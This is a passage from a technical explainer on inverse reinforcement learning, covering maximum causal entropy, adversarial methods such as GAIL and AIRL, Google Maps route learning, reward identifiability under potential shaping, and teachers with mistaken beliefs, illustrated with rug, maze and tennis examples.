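maximise E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] subject to μ(π) = μ(teacher)

The standard way to solve such a problem attaches a number to each constraint, and here those numbers turn out to be the reward weights w. The solution satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

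The first two equations together are the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary version, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft version replaces this maximum with a smooth approximation that is never lower. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that the approximation exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which is about 1.39 for four actions. The third equation is the softmax policy, which describes a noisily rational teacher with a coefficient of 1. Bayesian IRL uses the same form for the present choice but calculates Q as if the teacher will choose perfectly from the next step onwards, whereas here the teacher's future choices are noisy too.

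The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, working back from later states to earlier ones, and calculates the softmax policy.
2. The forward pass starts where the teacher started and follows this policy through the dynamics to find its expected feature counts.
3. The gradient step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the teacher's counts and the model's: w ← w + α( μ(teacher) − μ(model) ), where α is a small positive number.

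Both passes use the dynamics. In the original algorithm, the learner has to know p(s′ | s, a) and be able to list every state.

Suppose the learner has twenty recordings from the same door, and the person took the detour in nineteen of them. The learner fixes the reward for each step at −1 and starts with a weight of 0 for crossing the rug. The backward pass gives the straight route a value of −4 and the detour −6. This makes V about −3.87 and the probability of crossing e^(−4 + 3.87), or 0.88. The forward pass gives an average of 0.88 crossings per walk, while the teacher's average is 0.05. The gradient is 0.05 − 0.88 = −0.83, so the learner lowers the weight. With α = 1, the probability of crossing falls to 0.76 in the next round. The updates settle at a weight of −4.94, where the predicted crossing rate matches the teacher's one in twenty.

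With only the original recording, the teacher would average zero rug crossings and the model always slightly more, so the updates would increase the estimated penalty for crossing the rug without limit. A prior that makes very large penalties improbable prevents this.

Letting the person take any step from any square would also make the soft Bellman equation add up every path to the desk, including aimless ones. In a large open room, each extra step multiplies the number of paths by nearly four, but a step cost of 1 divides each path's weight by only e, or about 2.7. The wandering paths would therefore outweigh the direct ones, and the sum would be infinite. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives the exact condition for avoiding this, and reports sudden jumps in the training error when road costs came too close to zero.

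The model can fit real travellers' choices well. Ziebart and colleagues applied the approach to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing.

### The same equations in economics

Econometricians had arrived at these equations about twenty years earlier. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices. His model adds a hidden term to the value of each action to represent what the person knows but the observer doesn't. For each choice, the model draws new values of these terms from a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Averaging over the hidden terms gives exactly the softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation.

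Kang proves that the two models are equivalent if the hidden terms have a mean of zero and a scale that matches the weight on entropy. Any reward function then gives the same policy in both models, and the same probability for every possible recording. More recordings therefore can't show whether the person who crossed the rug once in twenty walks had a reason that the observer missed or acted a little randomly. Rawat and Rust find the first explanation more natural for people, since it is unclear why anyone would value randomness in their own behaviour.

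The estimation methods are also similar. Rust's algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner loop and adjusts the reward parameters in an outer loop to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. Rawat and Rust describe this as equivalent to matching feature counts. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a finite number of recordings, the two are exactly equivalent if each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, the teacher's feature counts partly reflect luck. For example, someone who slips will take more steps than intended, and a learner that matches their counts will match the slips too. Matching counts still has a computational advantage when outcomes are random, because the problem remains convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

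### Adversarial methods

A robot with many joints has too many states to list, and its engineers may have no formula for its dynamics. Adversarial methods replace the backward and forward passes by having the learner act in the environment or a simulator. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the teacher's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the teacher's. The two models improve in turn until the discriminator can no longer tell the learner's behaviour from the teacher's. These methods don't need a formula for the dynamics because the learner experiences their effects when it acts.

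Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Let d_T(s, a) be how often the teacher is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted, and let d_π(s, a) be the same for the learner. The best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_T(s, a) / ( d_T(s, a) + d_π(s, a) )

How often the teacher reaches a state depends on both the dynamics and what the teacher wants, so the learner's reward depends on both too. In the rug example, a learner would get a high score for walking on the squares beside the rug because the teacher was often there, and it would still get that score after somebody moved the rug. Once the learner matches the teacher perfectly, D is ½ everywhere, so the reward is the same everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that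 GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward function.

Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular structure:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy. If f could be any function of the state and action, it would converge during training to the logarithm of the teacher's policy. It would then reward the learner for doing what was best in the training environment. Fu and colleagues call this kind of reward "entangled". Splitting f into two parts is meant to prevent this. The function h estimates how much reward is likely to follow from a state, which depends on the dynamics, and g represents the reward itself. After training, engineers keep g and discard h. In the rug example, h would rise as the person got closer to the desk,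 and g would contain the penalty for being on the rug.

The training data alone don't determine this division between g and h, because a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. Fu and colleagues therefore make g depend only on the state. They prove that g then equals the teacher's reward plus a constant, if that reward also depends only on the state and each action has a single outcome. The first condition allows a dislike of being on the rug but not a dislike of turning left, which depends on the action.

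In the experiment with the disabled ant, GAIL failed and AIRL succeeded. Later evidence is more mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the experiment using sixteen recordings of a healthy ant. Its method produced a reward that transferred, and the damaged ant learned to prop itself up on its dead legs and crawl. But *f-IRL* failed to reproduce the published results for AIRL, so it compared its method with the originally published figures. The experiment is still useful for illustrating what transfer means, but it is weak evidence for how reliably AIRL achieves it.

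Economists have since adapted AIRL to rewards that depend on actions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. The researchers assumed that stopping brings a reward of zero and that nothing of value follows it. These assumptions determine h for someone who has stopped, which let the researchers work out the rewards for reading. They could then simulate pricing schemes, and they predicted that making the weaker episodes free would increase later purchases by the most willing customers.

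### Routes in Google Maps

Google's route-preference model applies IRL to a great deal of data. A road network suits the method because the dynamics are simple, with each turn leading to the next stretch of road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a network of about 200 million states and a reward function with 360 million parameters, most of them corrections for individual pieces of road. The 110 million training trips came from users of the app's navigation, and training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

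Learning a reward function was more practical for the team than learning a policy, because a policy would need separate instructions at each junction for every possible destination. The reward for driving along a road is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can calculate the rewards in advance, store them, and find a good route for each request with an ordinary path-search algorithm.

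The team's own algorithm treats drivers as noisily rational for their next H decisions and assumes that they follow the best path after that. Setting H to 0 gives a version of the maximum margin method, setting it to 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and leaving it unlimited gives maximum entropy. H = 10 gave the best results and made training 70% faster than maximum entropy. The team thinks this is because people consider many possibilities nearby and rely on approximations for the rest of the journey, but did not test this explanation separately.

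The table shows how often each method's recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took, in tests covering nine metropolitan areas. The four IRL methods used the same kind of reward function.

| Method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 49.9% | 55.5% |
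| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Google's algorithm, H = 10 or similar | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The advertised improvement of 16 to 24% is relative to the hand-tuned system. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which Google had no worldwide data. The choice among the probabilistic algorithms made little difference. A richer reward function mattered more, since Google's algorithm matched only 45.5% of driving routes when it used a weighted sum of road features.

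Some of the rewards the model learned reflect errors in the map rather than travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road, which cancelled out the mistaken penalty. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a stretch that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. These rewards improve the recommendations as long as the errors remain. But if someone corrected the map without retraining the model, it would recommend the Nottingham road too often.

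The measure of success shows only that the recommendations are closer to what people do, which is not quite the same as what they would prefer if they knew every route. Some travellers may also have taken a road because the navigation app they were using suggested it.

### When is it worth inferring a target?

When conditions stay the same, behavioural cloning also has the advantage of needing neither a model of the dynamics nor a planner. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out that a correct solution to its IRL problem also fits the teacher's actions as well as possible, but fitting the actions is not enough to solve it. Inferring the reward is therefore extra work for someone who only wants imitation and expects neither the dynamics nor the teacher's incentives to change.

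Until recently, the known guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning, even though IRL uses knowledge of the dynamics that cloning ignores. With n demonstrations, the error bound shrank in proportion to 1/n for cloning but only 1/√n for IRL, so halving it took twice as many demonstrations for cloning and four times as many for IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, matching the rate for cloning. IRL may still need fewer demonstrations in practice if a few features describe the target well, because estimating only the penalty for crossing a rug, for example, requires less information than learning what to do on every square.

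Other recent work uses cloning as the first stage of IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that the logarithm of the teacher's policy, log π(a | s), is itself a reward function that explains the teacher's behaviour. It is a poor guide to a changed environment, because it rewards each action for being what the teacher usually did. To get a more informative answer, the analyst adds an assumption, such as that a reference action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state. Only one reward function then fits, and the learner can find it in three steps:

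1. Train a classifier to predict the teacher's action from the state, which gives log π(a | s).
2. Use regression on the recorded transitions to solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, a₀).
3. Calculate the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀).

The first step is behavioural cloning, and only the second step uses the dynamics. The learner doesn't have to solve a new planning problem each time it adjusts the reward. In the paper's experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method, and stayed accurate as the number of possible actions grew.

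The simplified rug example doesn't need the regression, because the person makes only one choice. They took the detour in 95% of walks and the straight route in 5%, so the detour is worth log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, more to them. The detour also takes two extra steps, so the penalty for crossing the rug must be 4.94, the same figure that the maximum causal entropy algorithm reached by repeated adjustment. Economists have used this kind of shortcut since Hotz and Miller published it in 1993.

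The same paper shows that cloning is enough for comparing policies if the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. In that case, log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, so an analyst doesn't need to recover the teacher's actual reward. The actual reward matters if the dynamics or the discount factor change, or if the analyst wants to interpret the reward itself.

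For those cases, Lazzati and Metelli bound the effect of estimation errors. Their learner estimates a kind of average of the reward functions that fit the teacher's behaviour. If this estimate is off by at most ε for every state and action, the learner's estimate of the best value achievable in a new environment is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ is 0.9. More demonstrations reduce ε, but they do not show that the average is close to what the teacher wants.

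Assumptions about a reference action carry a similar risk. Rawat and Rust warn that a false assumption can produce a reward that fits the recorded behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions in a new environment. For example, an analyst who assumed that a step forward is worth zero on every square would misread the person's dislike of the rug as a bonus for stepping left at the door.

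## How much of the target does behaviour reveal when the dynamics are known?

An analyst who makes a false assumption about a reference action can end up with the wrong reward function, but without some assumption of this kind, no amount of data can identify a single reward function. This is true even if the reward function is the only unknown, the teacher is noisily rational with a coefficient of 1, the teacher and the learner both know the dynamics, and the learner has watched long enough to know exactly how often the teacher takes each action in each state.

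### Unknowns and observations

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) compares the number of unknowns with the number of things the learner can observe. Suppose the room with the rug has 30 squares and the person can step in four directions from each. A reward function consists of 120 numbers. On each square, the learner observes four probabilities, but these add up to 1, so the fourth follows from the other three. The room provides 90 independent observations, which leaves 30 numbers undetermined, one for each square. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknowns and n(k − 1) observations, so n unknowns remain however long the learner watches.

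A teacher who never made a mistake would reveal even less, because the learner would see which action is best in each state but not by how much. If the teacher is noisily rational, the learner can infer how strong their preferences are from how often they choose each action. The person who took the detour on 95% of walks valued it 2.94 more than the straight route, while someone who took it on 60% would value it only 0.41 more. Calculating these figures requires knowing how noisy the teacher is.

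### Potential shaping

The undetermined numbers have a simple form. Let h be any function that gives each state a number, and define a new reward function:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The new reward is the old one plus the discounted expected value of h in the next state, minus its value in the current state. This change is called potential shaping. If a hillside walk earned a bonus for each metre climbed and lost the same amount for each metre descended, the total bonus would depend only on where the walk started and ended. AIRL's discriminator contains the same expression.

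To see that shaping leaves the policy unchanged, suppose that it lowers the value of each state by h(s), so that V′(s) = V(s) − h(s). Then

Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V′(s′) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

because the two terms containing h(s′) cancel. Every action available in a state loses the same amount, h(s). The soft Bellman equation then gives V′(s) = log Σ exp Q′(s, a) = V(s) − h(s), as supposed, and that equation has only one solution. The new policy is

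π′(a | s) = exp( Q′(s, a) − V′(s) ) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) = π(a | s)

Conversely, reward functions that lead to the same policy under the same dynamics can differ only by shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for the entropy-based model. Shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity here, and the 30 undetermined numbers are the values of h on the 30 squares.

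If h is the teacher's own value function V, the shaped reward is r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s), which equals Q(s, a) − V(s), or log π(a | s). With this reward, the value of every state is log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. A teacher with this reward would never need to look ahead, because the reward for each action would already account for everything that follows from it. The same recording therefore fits both a teacher who plans far ahead and one who cares only about the next step.

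### Same choices, different rewards

Shaping does no harm while the dynamics stay the same, but it can when they change. In a small example without discounting, a person in state S can take action a, which leads to state X, or action b, which leads to state Y. The only action available in X and Y is to leave, which ends the episode. The true reward is 1 for b and 0 for everything else.

An alternative reward function gives 10 for a, −10 for leaving X and 1 for b. It is the true reward shaped by a function h that is 10 in X and 0 elsewhere. Going through X gives a total of 10 − 10 = 0, and going through Y gives 1, just as with the true reward. Under either reward function, a perfectly rational person would choose b, and a noisily rational one would choose b with probability e / (1 + e), or about 0.73.

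Now suppose a starts leading to Y. Under the true reward, a is still worth 0 and b is still worth 1. Under the rival, a now earns 10 with no penalty to cancel it, because nobody passes through X any more. A noisily rational learner that had inferred the rival would take b only about once in 8,000 attempts. The table lists two more reward functions that fit the original behaviour perfectly.

| Reward function | a | b | Leaving X | Leaving Y | Probability of b at first | Probability of b once a leads to Y |
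|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Shaped rival | 10 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.0001 |
| Reward for Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Log of the policy | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The log of the policy gives the right prediction here only because the person values action b itself. If they took b to reach Y, they would be indifferent once both actions led there, and the log of the policy would give the wrong prediction.

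The rival fails because it gives action a the bonus that originally belonged to arriving in X. In their 1999 analysis of shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the next state as well. A bonus for arriving in X would disappear once a no longer led there, and b would then be the best action under the rival. But as Cao and colleagues point out, letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing while the dynamics are fixed. The learner therefore can't tell from the original behaviour whether to attach the bonus to the action or to the arrival.

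### Assumptions that narrow the set

Economists usually fix the values of h by assuming a reward for a reference, or "anchor", action. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, Kang explains, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies the cost of a new one instead of inferring it from behaviour. If the anchor action aₛ has a reward of zero, the soft Bellman equation becomes

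V(s) = −log π(aₛ | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, aₛ) V(s′)

The learner knows everything in this equation except V, and only one V satisfies it. The less often the teacher takes an action that brings no reward, the more the alternatives must be worth. Once the learner knows V, it can calculate the reward for every other action.

In the S, X, Y example, an analyst could anchor the reward by assuming that a and both ways of leaving are worth zero, and would then recover the true reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But if the person wanted to reach Y, an analyst using the same anchor would still attribute the whole difference to b.

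A learner could instead assume that rewards depend only on the state. The actions a and b would then have the same reward, so the person must prefer Y to X by 1. Given the same behaviour, the anchor leads to the first row of the table and this assumption to the third. The state-only assumption determines the reward up to a constant only if different actions lead to sufficiently different next states. If every step from a square ended in the same place, a learner could not tell from the person's choice of step which places they liked. According to Kang, AIRL also needs suitably connected states and training that reaches its exact equilibrium. The ambiguity can return if any of AIRL's conditions fails.

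A deadline can help reveal the teacher's rewards if they stay the same over time. On the last step, the teacher has only a final payoff left to plan for, which Cao and colleagues assume the learner knows. Choices on that step therefore reveal differences in immediate reward, and earlier choices show how the teacher weighs immediate rewards against later ones. This works only if the teacher can reach every state in the same number of steps. Suppose a person must move every turn and always alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard. Adding 1 to all rewards on black squares and subtracting 1/γ from those on white squares would not change their behaviour. If each action has a single outcome, letting the person wait a turn at the starting square solves this problem, provided they can reach every square and the deadline allows at least one step more than the farthest square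 requires.

Another approach is to prefer simple reward functions. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study teachers whose rewards may change during an episode, which adds a new set of unknowns at every step. Their algorithm provably finds a reward function that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end of the episode and changes the rewards only when the current set can no longer explain the behaviour. A second method looks for a reward function built from as few features as possible, without being given a list of features.

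Preferring simple rewards rules out some strange candidates but rarely leaves only one. In the S, X, Y example, it rules out the rival, which has three non-zero numbers where the true reward has one. But a reward of 1 for leaving Y also has only one non-zero number, and so does a penalty of 1 for action a or for leaving X. Shehab and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that moves from A to B, which could mean that it likes B or that it dislikes A.

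### Watching the same teacher elsewhere

A learner can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by watching the same teacher under different dynamics. Suppose a now leads to Y, and the learner sees the teacher still choose b 73% of the time. This rules out the second and third rows of the table. Both actions now lead to the same place, so the teacher must value b itself 1 more than a. In the original environment, b followed by Y was also worth 1 more than a followed by X, so leaving X must be worth the same as leaving Y.

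Cao and colleagues prove that observing a teacher with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine that function up to a constant. A constant added to every reward, including those after the task is done, never affects a choice, so no observation can reveal it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means in terms of shaping. The method fails if the learner can get the same new reward by shaping the original with one function in the first environment and another in the second, unless the new reward differs from the original only by a constant. The environments can differ in the discount factor alone, since a patient person and an impatient one weigh the same future differently.

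*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical test for this condition. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each of the two environments, 2n numbers in total. Because both environments have the same reward function, each state and action gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one number undetermined.

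In tests, all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions met the condition. So did two versions of a 100-square grid in which a step went to a random neighbouring square 20% or 40% of the time. These experiments used exactly calculated teacher policies, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how well the method would work on recordings of people.

Two environments can meet the condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that in the second environment a leads to Y 1% of the time and otherwise still leads to X. The preference between X and Y then affects the difference between the two recordings only a hundredth as much as it would if a always led to Y. If the learner estimated the probability of b from one recording as 0.74 instead of 0.73, its estimate of that preference would be off by about 5. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized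 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses angles to measure how much two environments differ. The first angle is always zero, and the inferred reward transfers better to a new environment when the second is larger.

Some parts of a target remain hidden no matter how many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any reward function when the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or a stock price. A person might carry an umbrella whether they enjoy rain or put up with it, and adding a bonus for rainy days to their reward function would not change anything they do. The learner can predict their behaviour without knowing whether they like rain, but such hidden preferences would matter to a robot that could change something the person could not. If only the robot controls the heating, it can't rely on the person's past choices to reveal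 which temperature they like.

### Choosing which environments to use

Changing the environment can be easier than collecting more demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose, from a fixed list, the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates.

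Their method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the listed environments in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough to choose between them.
2. In the active phase, it updates its estimate of the reward after each round and asks for the next demonstration in the environment that promises the most new information.

Demonstrations reveal more about the reward when a slight change in it would change the expert's behaviour more. In the original S, X, Y environment, increasing the reward for a and reducing the reward for leaving X by the same amount has no effect on behaviour, so the learner can't detect such a change from more demonstrations there. Once a leads to Y, the same change has a large effect on behaviour. The learner looks for environments where behaviour is sensitive to the parts of the reward it is still uncertain about.

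Villin and colleagues measure success by how much value a learner loses when it acts on its estimated reward instead of the true one, in the worst of the listed environments. After a long enough warm-up, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations. A longer list of environments may require a longer warm-up but doesn't change this rate. In an environment outside the list, the learner may have an additional loss that more demonstrations from the listed environments can't remove. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a 1/n rate for a single environment, which is similarly limited because it covers only errors in the aspects of the reward that behaviour in that environment can reveal.

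The experiments used simulated experts. In one, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as it did with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. The paper's advertised fivefold saving comes from this version, which omits the warm-up that the proof requires. The two-phase version used a third of its budget on the warm-up and caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The researchers believe the warm-up in their theory is longer than necessary.

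The learner often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. An expert in such a maze wandered evenly over the open squares, which showed that those squares were all worth the same. This inference depends heavily on the model of the teacher, since a real person who couldn't reach a goal might stop moving.

In another experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations from sets of ten randomly generated environments. In one type of set, the ten environments differed from each other by similar amounts, and in the other, some were much more alike than others. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100.

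| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Two phases | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from simply using several environments, and choosing them actively matters more when some are redundant. With only one environment, IRL did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns. A reward function inferred from a single environment may be a worse guide than a copy of the policy, even though reward functions can in principle transfer to new dynamics.

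The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner knows, that the learner knows each environment's dynamics exactly, and that the expert is noisily rational to a known degree. Villin and colleagues extend the results to experts who depart from this model, with an extra error that grows with the departure. They have not yet tested the method on problems too large for exact calculation. A human expert would also have to understand each new environment well enough to plan in it.

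### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

Even when several reward functions fit the teacher's behaviour, the learner may be able to predict what the teacher would do under new dynamics. According to Rolland and colleagues, it can do so if and only if watching the teacher in the new environment would not rule out any of these reward functions. Otherwise, at least one of them gives a wrong prediction.

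After the two recordings in the S, X, Y example, the learner knows that b is worth 1 more than a and that leaving X and leaving Y are worth the same. It doesn't know whether leaving them is pleasant or unpleasant. It can still predict the person's choices whatever the probabilities that a and b lead to X or Y. But it can't predict what the person would choose if b ended the episode immediately, because that depends on whether the person minds the extra step of leaving X or Y.

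Rolland and colleagues tested this idea on a grid where the wind pushes the agent one square further in a random direction. Nothing the agent does affects the wind, so the reward stays ambiguous however many teachers the learner observes. But after watching four teachers, each facing different wind probabilities, the learner could calculate the right policy for other wind probabilities. In a model of a company's investment decisions, observing two companies with slightly different uncertainty about productivity was enough to predict behaviour when uncertainty was much higher. The reward was again ambiguous, but it was fully determined once the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the value of equipment.

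A learner can sometimes also predict how a change in the teacher's patience, or discount factor, would affect behaviour. Watching teachers with two different discount factors in the same environment is enough to predict behaviour with any other discount factor, if there is an action that can be taken before or after any other action with the same result. Steps on an open grid have this property, because left then forward ends on the same square as forward then left. The property fails at the walls, but the predictions were still correct in a test.

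Economists can also predict some effects of a policy change without inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust explain that this is possible when the policy has varied enough in the past for the analyst to see how people responded. But the analyst can't use a model without preferences to assess whether the change would make people better off.

The S, X, Y example shows why good predictions of behaviour aren't enough for that. Suppose a robot could carry the person straight to X or Y, and had only seen them choose between a and b in the original environment. Under the true reward, the person wouldn't care which one the robot took them to. Under the reward for Y, they would prefer Y by 1, and under the shaped rival, they would prefer it by 10.

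## What if the dynamics are unknown, or the teacher is wrong about them?

The results on identifying a reward function assume that the teacher and the learner both know the dynamics. A robot that has just arrived in a house doesn't know them, and the person it watches may be mistaken about them. Someone who wrongly thinks a rug is slippery will walk around it, and so will someone who wants to keep it clean. A robot that confuses the two will either dirty a rug its owner wants clean or keep taking a needless detour.

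### Three versions of the dynamics

The real dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), determine where each step ends. The teacher has a belief about them, p_T(s′ | s, a), and the learner has its own estimate, p_L(s′ | s, a). A noisily rational teacher chooses actions according to

Q_T(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p_T(s′ | s, a) V_T(s′)

where V_T(s′) is the value the teacher expects from s′ onwards. Only the teacher's belief appears in this expression. The real dynamics affect what happens next, so a person who expects the rug to grip will step onto it and may then slide.

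The learner should therefore use p_T to interpret the teacher's choices and p_L to plan its own. If it interprets the choices with p_L, it will mistake the teacher's errors for preferences, and if it plans with p_T, it will repeat those errors. But a teacher often knows the house better than the learner, and then the teacher's choices can also help improve p_L.

Allowing for mistaken beliefs makes it much harder to identify what the teacher wants. In the room with 30 squares and four actions, the reward function had 120 unknown numbers and the learner had 90 independent observations. If the teacher could believe that a step ends anywhere in the room, each of the 120 pairs of square and action would add 29 unknown probabilities, or 3,480 in total. Rawat and Rust describe the aim of structural econometrics as inferring the discount factor, the rewards and the believed transition probabilities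 from a policy. Rational expectations, the assumption that beliefs match the real probabilities, removes all 3,480 unknowns if the analyst can estimate the real dynamics, but it also assumes that the person isn't wrong about the rug.

### A third explanation for the detour

The earlier calculation compared target A, under which the person cares only about speed, with target B, under which crossing the rug carries an extra penalty of 5. Under a third hypothesis, C, the person cares only about speed but believes that crossing the rug carries a one-half chance of a fall, which would cost as much time as ten steps. The expected cost of falling is 5 steps, so the straight route is worth −4 − 5 = −9 to this person, exactly as under B:

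P(detour | C) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.95

If the learner starts by considering all three hypotheses equally likely, one detour lowers the probability of A to 0.06 and raises B and C to 0.47 each. A second detour lowers A to 0.01 and raises B and C to 0.50 each. Further walks can't separate B from C, because both make the same prediction every time. The earlier figure of 0.89 for B depended on leaving C out.

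Separating B from C requires changing the person's belief about the rug without changing what they want. The robot could let them watch it cross without slipping, or show them the rubber backing. If this convinces them that the rug grips, C makes the same prediction as A from then on.

| Hypothesis | Chance of a detour at first | Probability after one detour | Chance of a detour once the person knows the rug grips | Robot's best route if the rug grips |
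|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants speed, thinks the rug is firm | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Across |
| B: wants the rug kept clean | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.95 | Around |
| C: wants speed, thinks the rug is slippery | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.12 | Across |

If the person still walks around the rug, the probability of B rises to 0.88 and C falls to 0.11. If they cross it, C rises to 0.85 and A to 0.11, while B falls to 0.05. These figures assume that the demonstration convinced the person. If they still didn't trust the rug, they would walk around it, just as they would if they wanted to keep it clean.

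The robot may have to act before it can find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose it has tested the rug and knows that the rug grips. Crossing is worth −4 under A and C but −9 under B, so its average value is −6.35 given the probabilities after one detour. Going around is worth −6 under all three, so it is slightly better. The robot should cross once the probability of B is below 0.4, as it would be if the person crossed after seeing that the rug was safe. If the robot instead finds that the rug is slippery, and that slipping would delay it by more than two steps on average, it should go around whichever hypothesis is true.

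### When the target is known

Learning someone's beliefs from their choices is easiest when there is little doubt about what they want. A professional tennis player serving in a tournament presumably wants to win. The server can aim to the receiver's left, right or body, and has to vary the direction because the receiver tries to anticipate it. In a game-theoretic equilibrium, every direction the server uses must be equally good, since the server would otherwise use a better one more often.

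Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, tested this theory on nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted it very closely, and women's somewhat less well. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, instead studied the chance of winning a whole service game, which is a run of points with the same server. In equilibrium, this chance should be the same for every serve strategy a player might use, but the data contradicted this. The researchers then calculated each player's best strategy with dynamic programming, which works back from the end of the game. For most elite servers, this strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the one they actually used.

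The same choices can be evidence of what servers believe, and this is what Rawat and Rust cite the study for. A simplified case with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a noisily rational server has a coefficient of 10 on the probability of winning the point, and serves to the left 60% of the time and to the right 40%. The believed difference in success is then

log(0.6 / 0.4) / 10 ≈ 0.04

so the server thinks that serving left wins 4 percentage points more often. If the match records show that it wins 4 points less often, the server is wrong by 8 points. The choices don't reveal whether the server expects to win half of the points or two thirds, because only the difference affects the choice. The analyst also has to know the coefficient.

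This inference depends heavily on what the analyst assumes the server wants. A server who enjoys winning with a single unreturnable shot may choose riskier serves while knowing exactly how often they succeed, and an analyst who assumes that only winning matters will mistake this for overconfidence. A server may also have accurate beliefs but plan poorly, failing to work out the best strategy from them.

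### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

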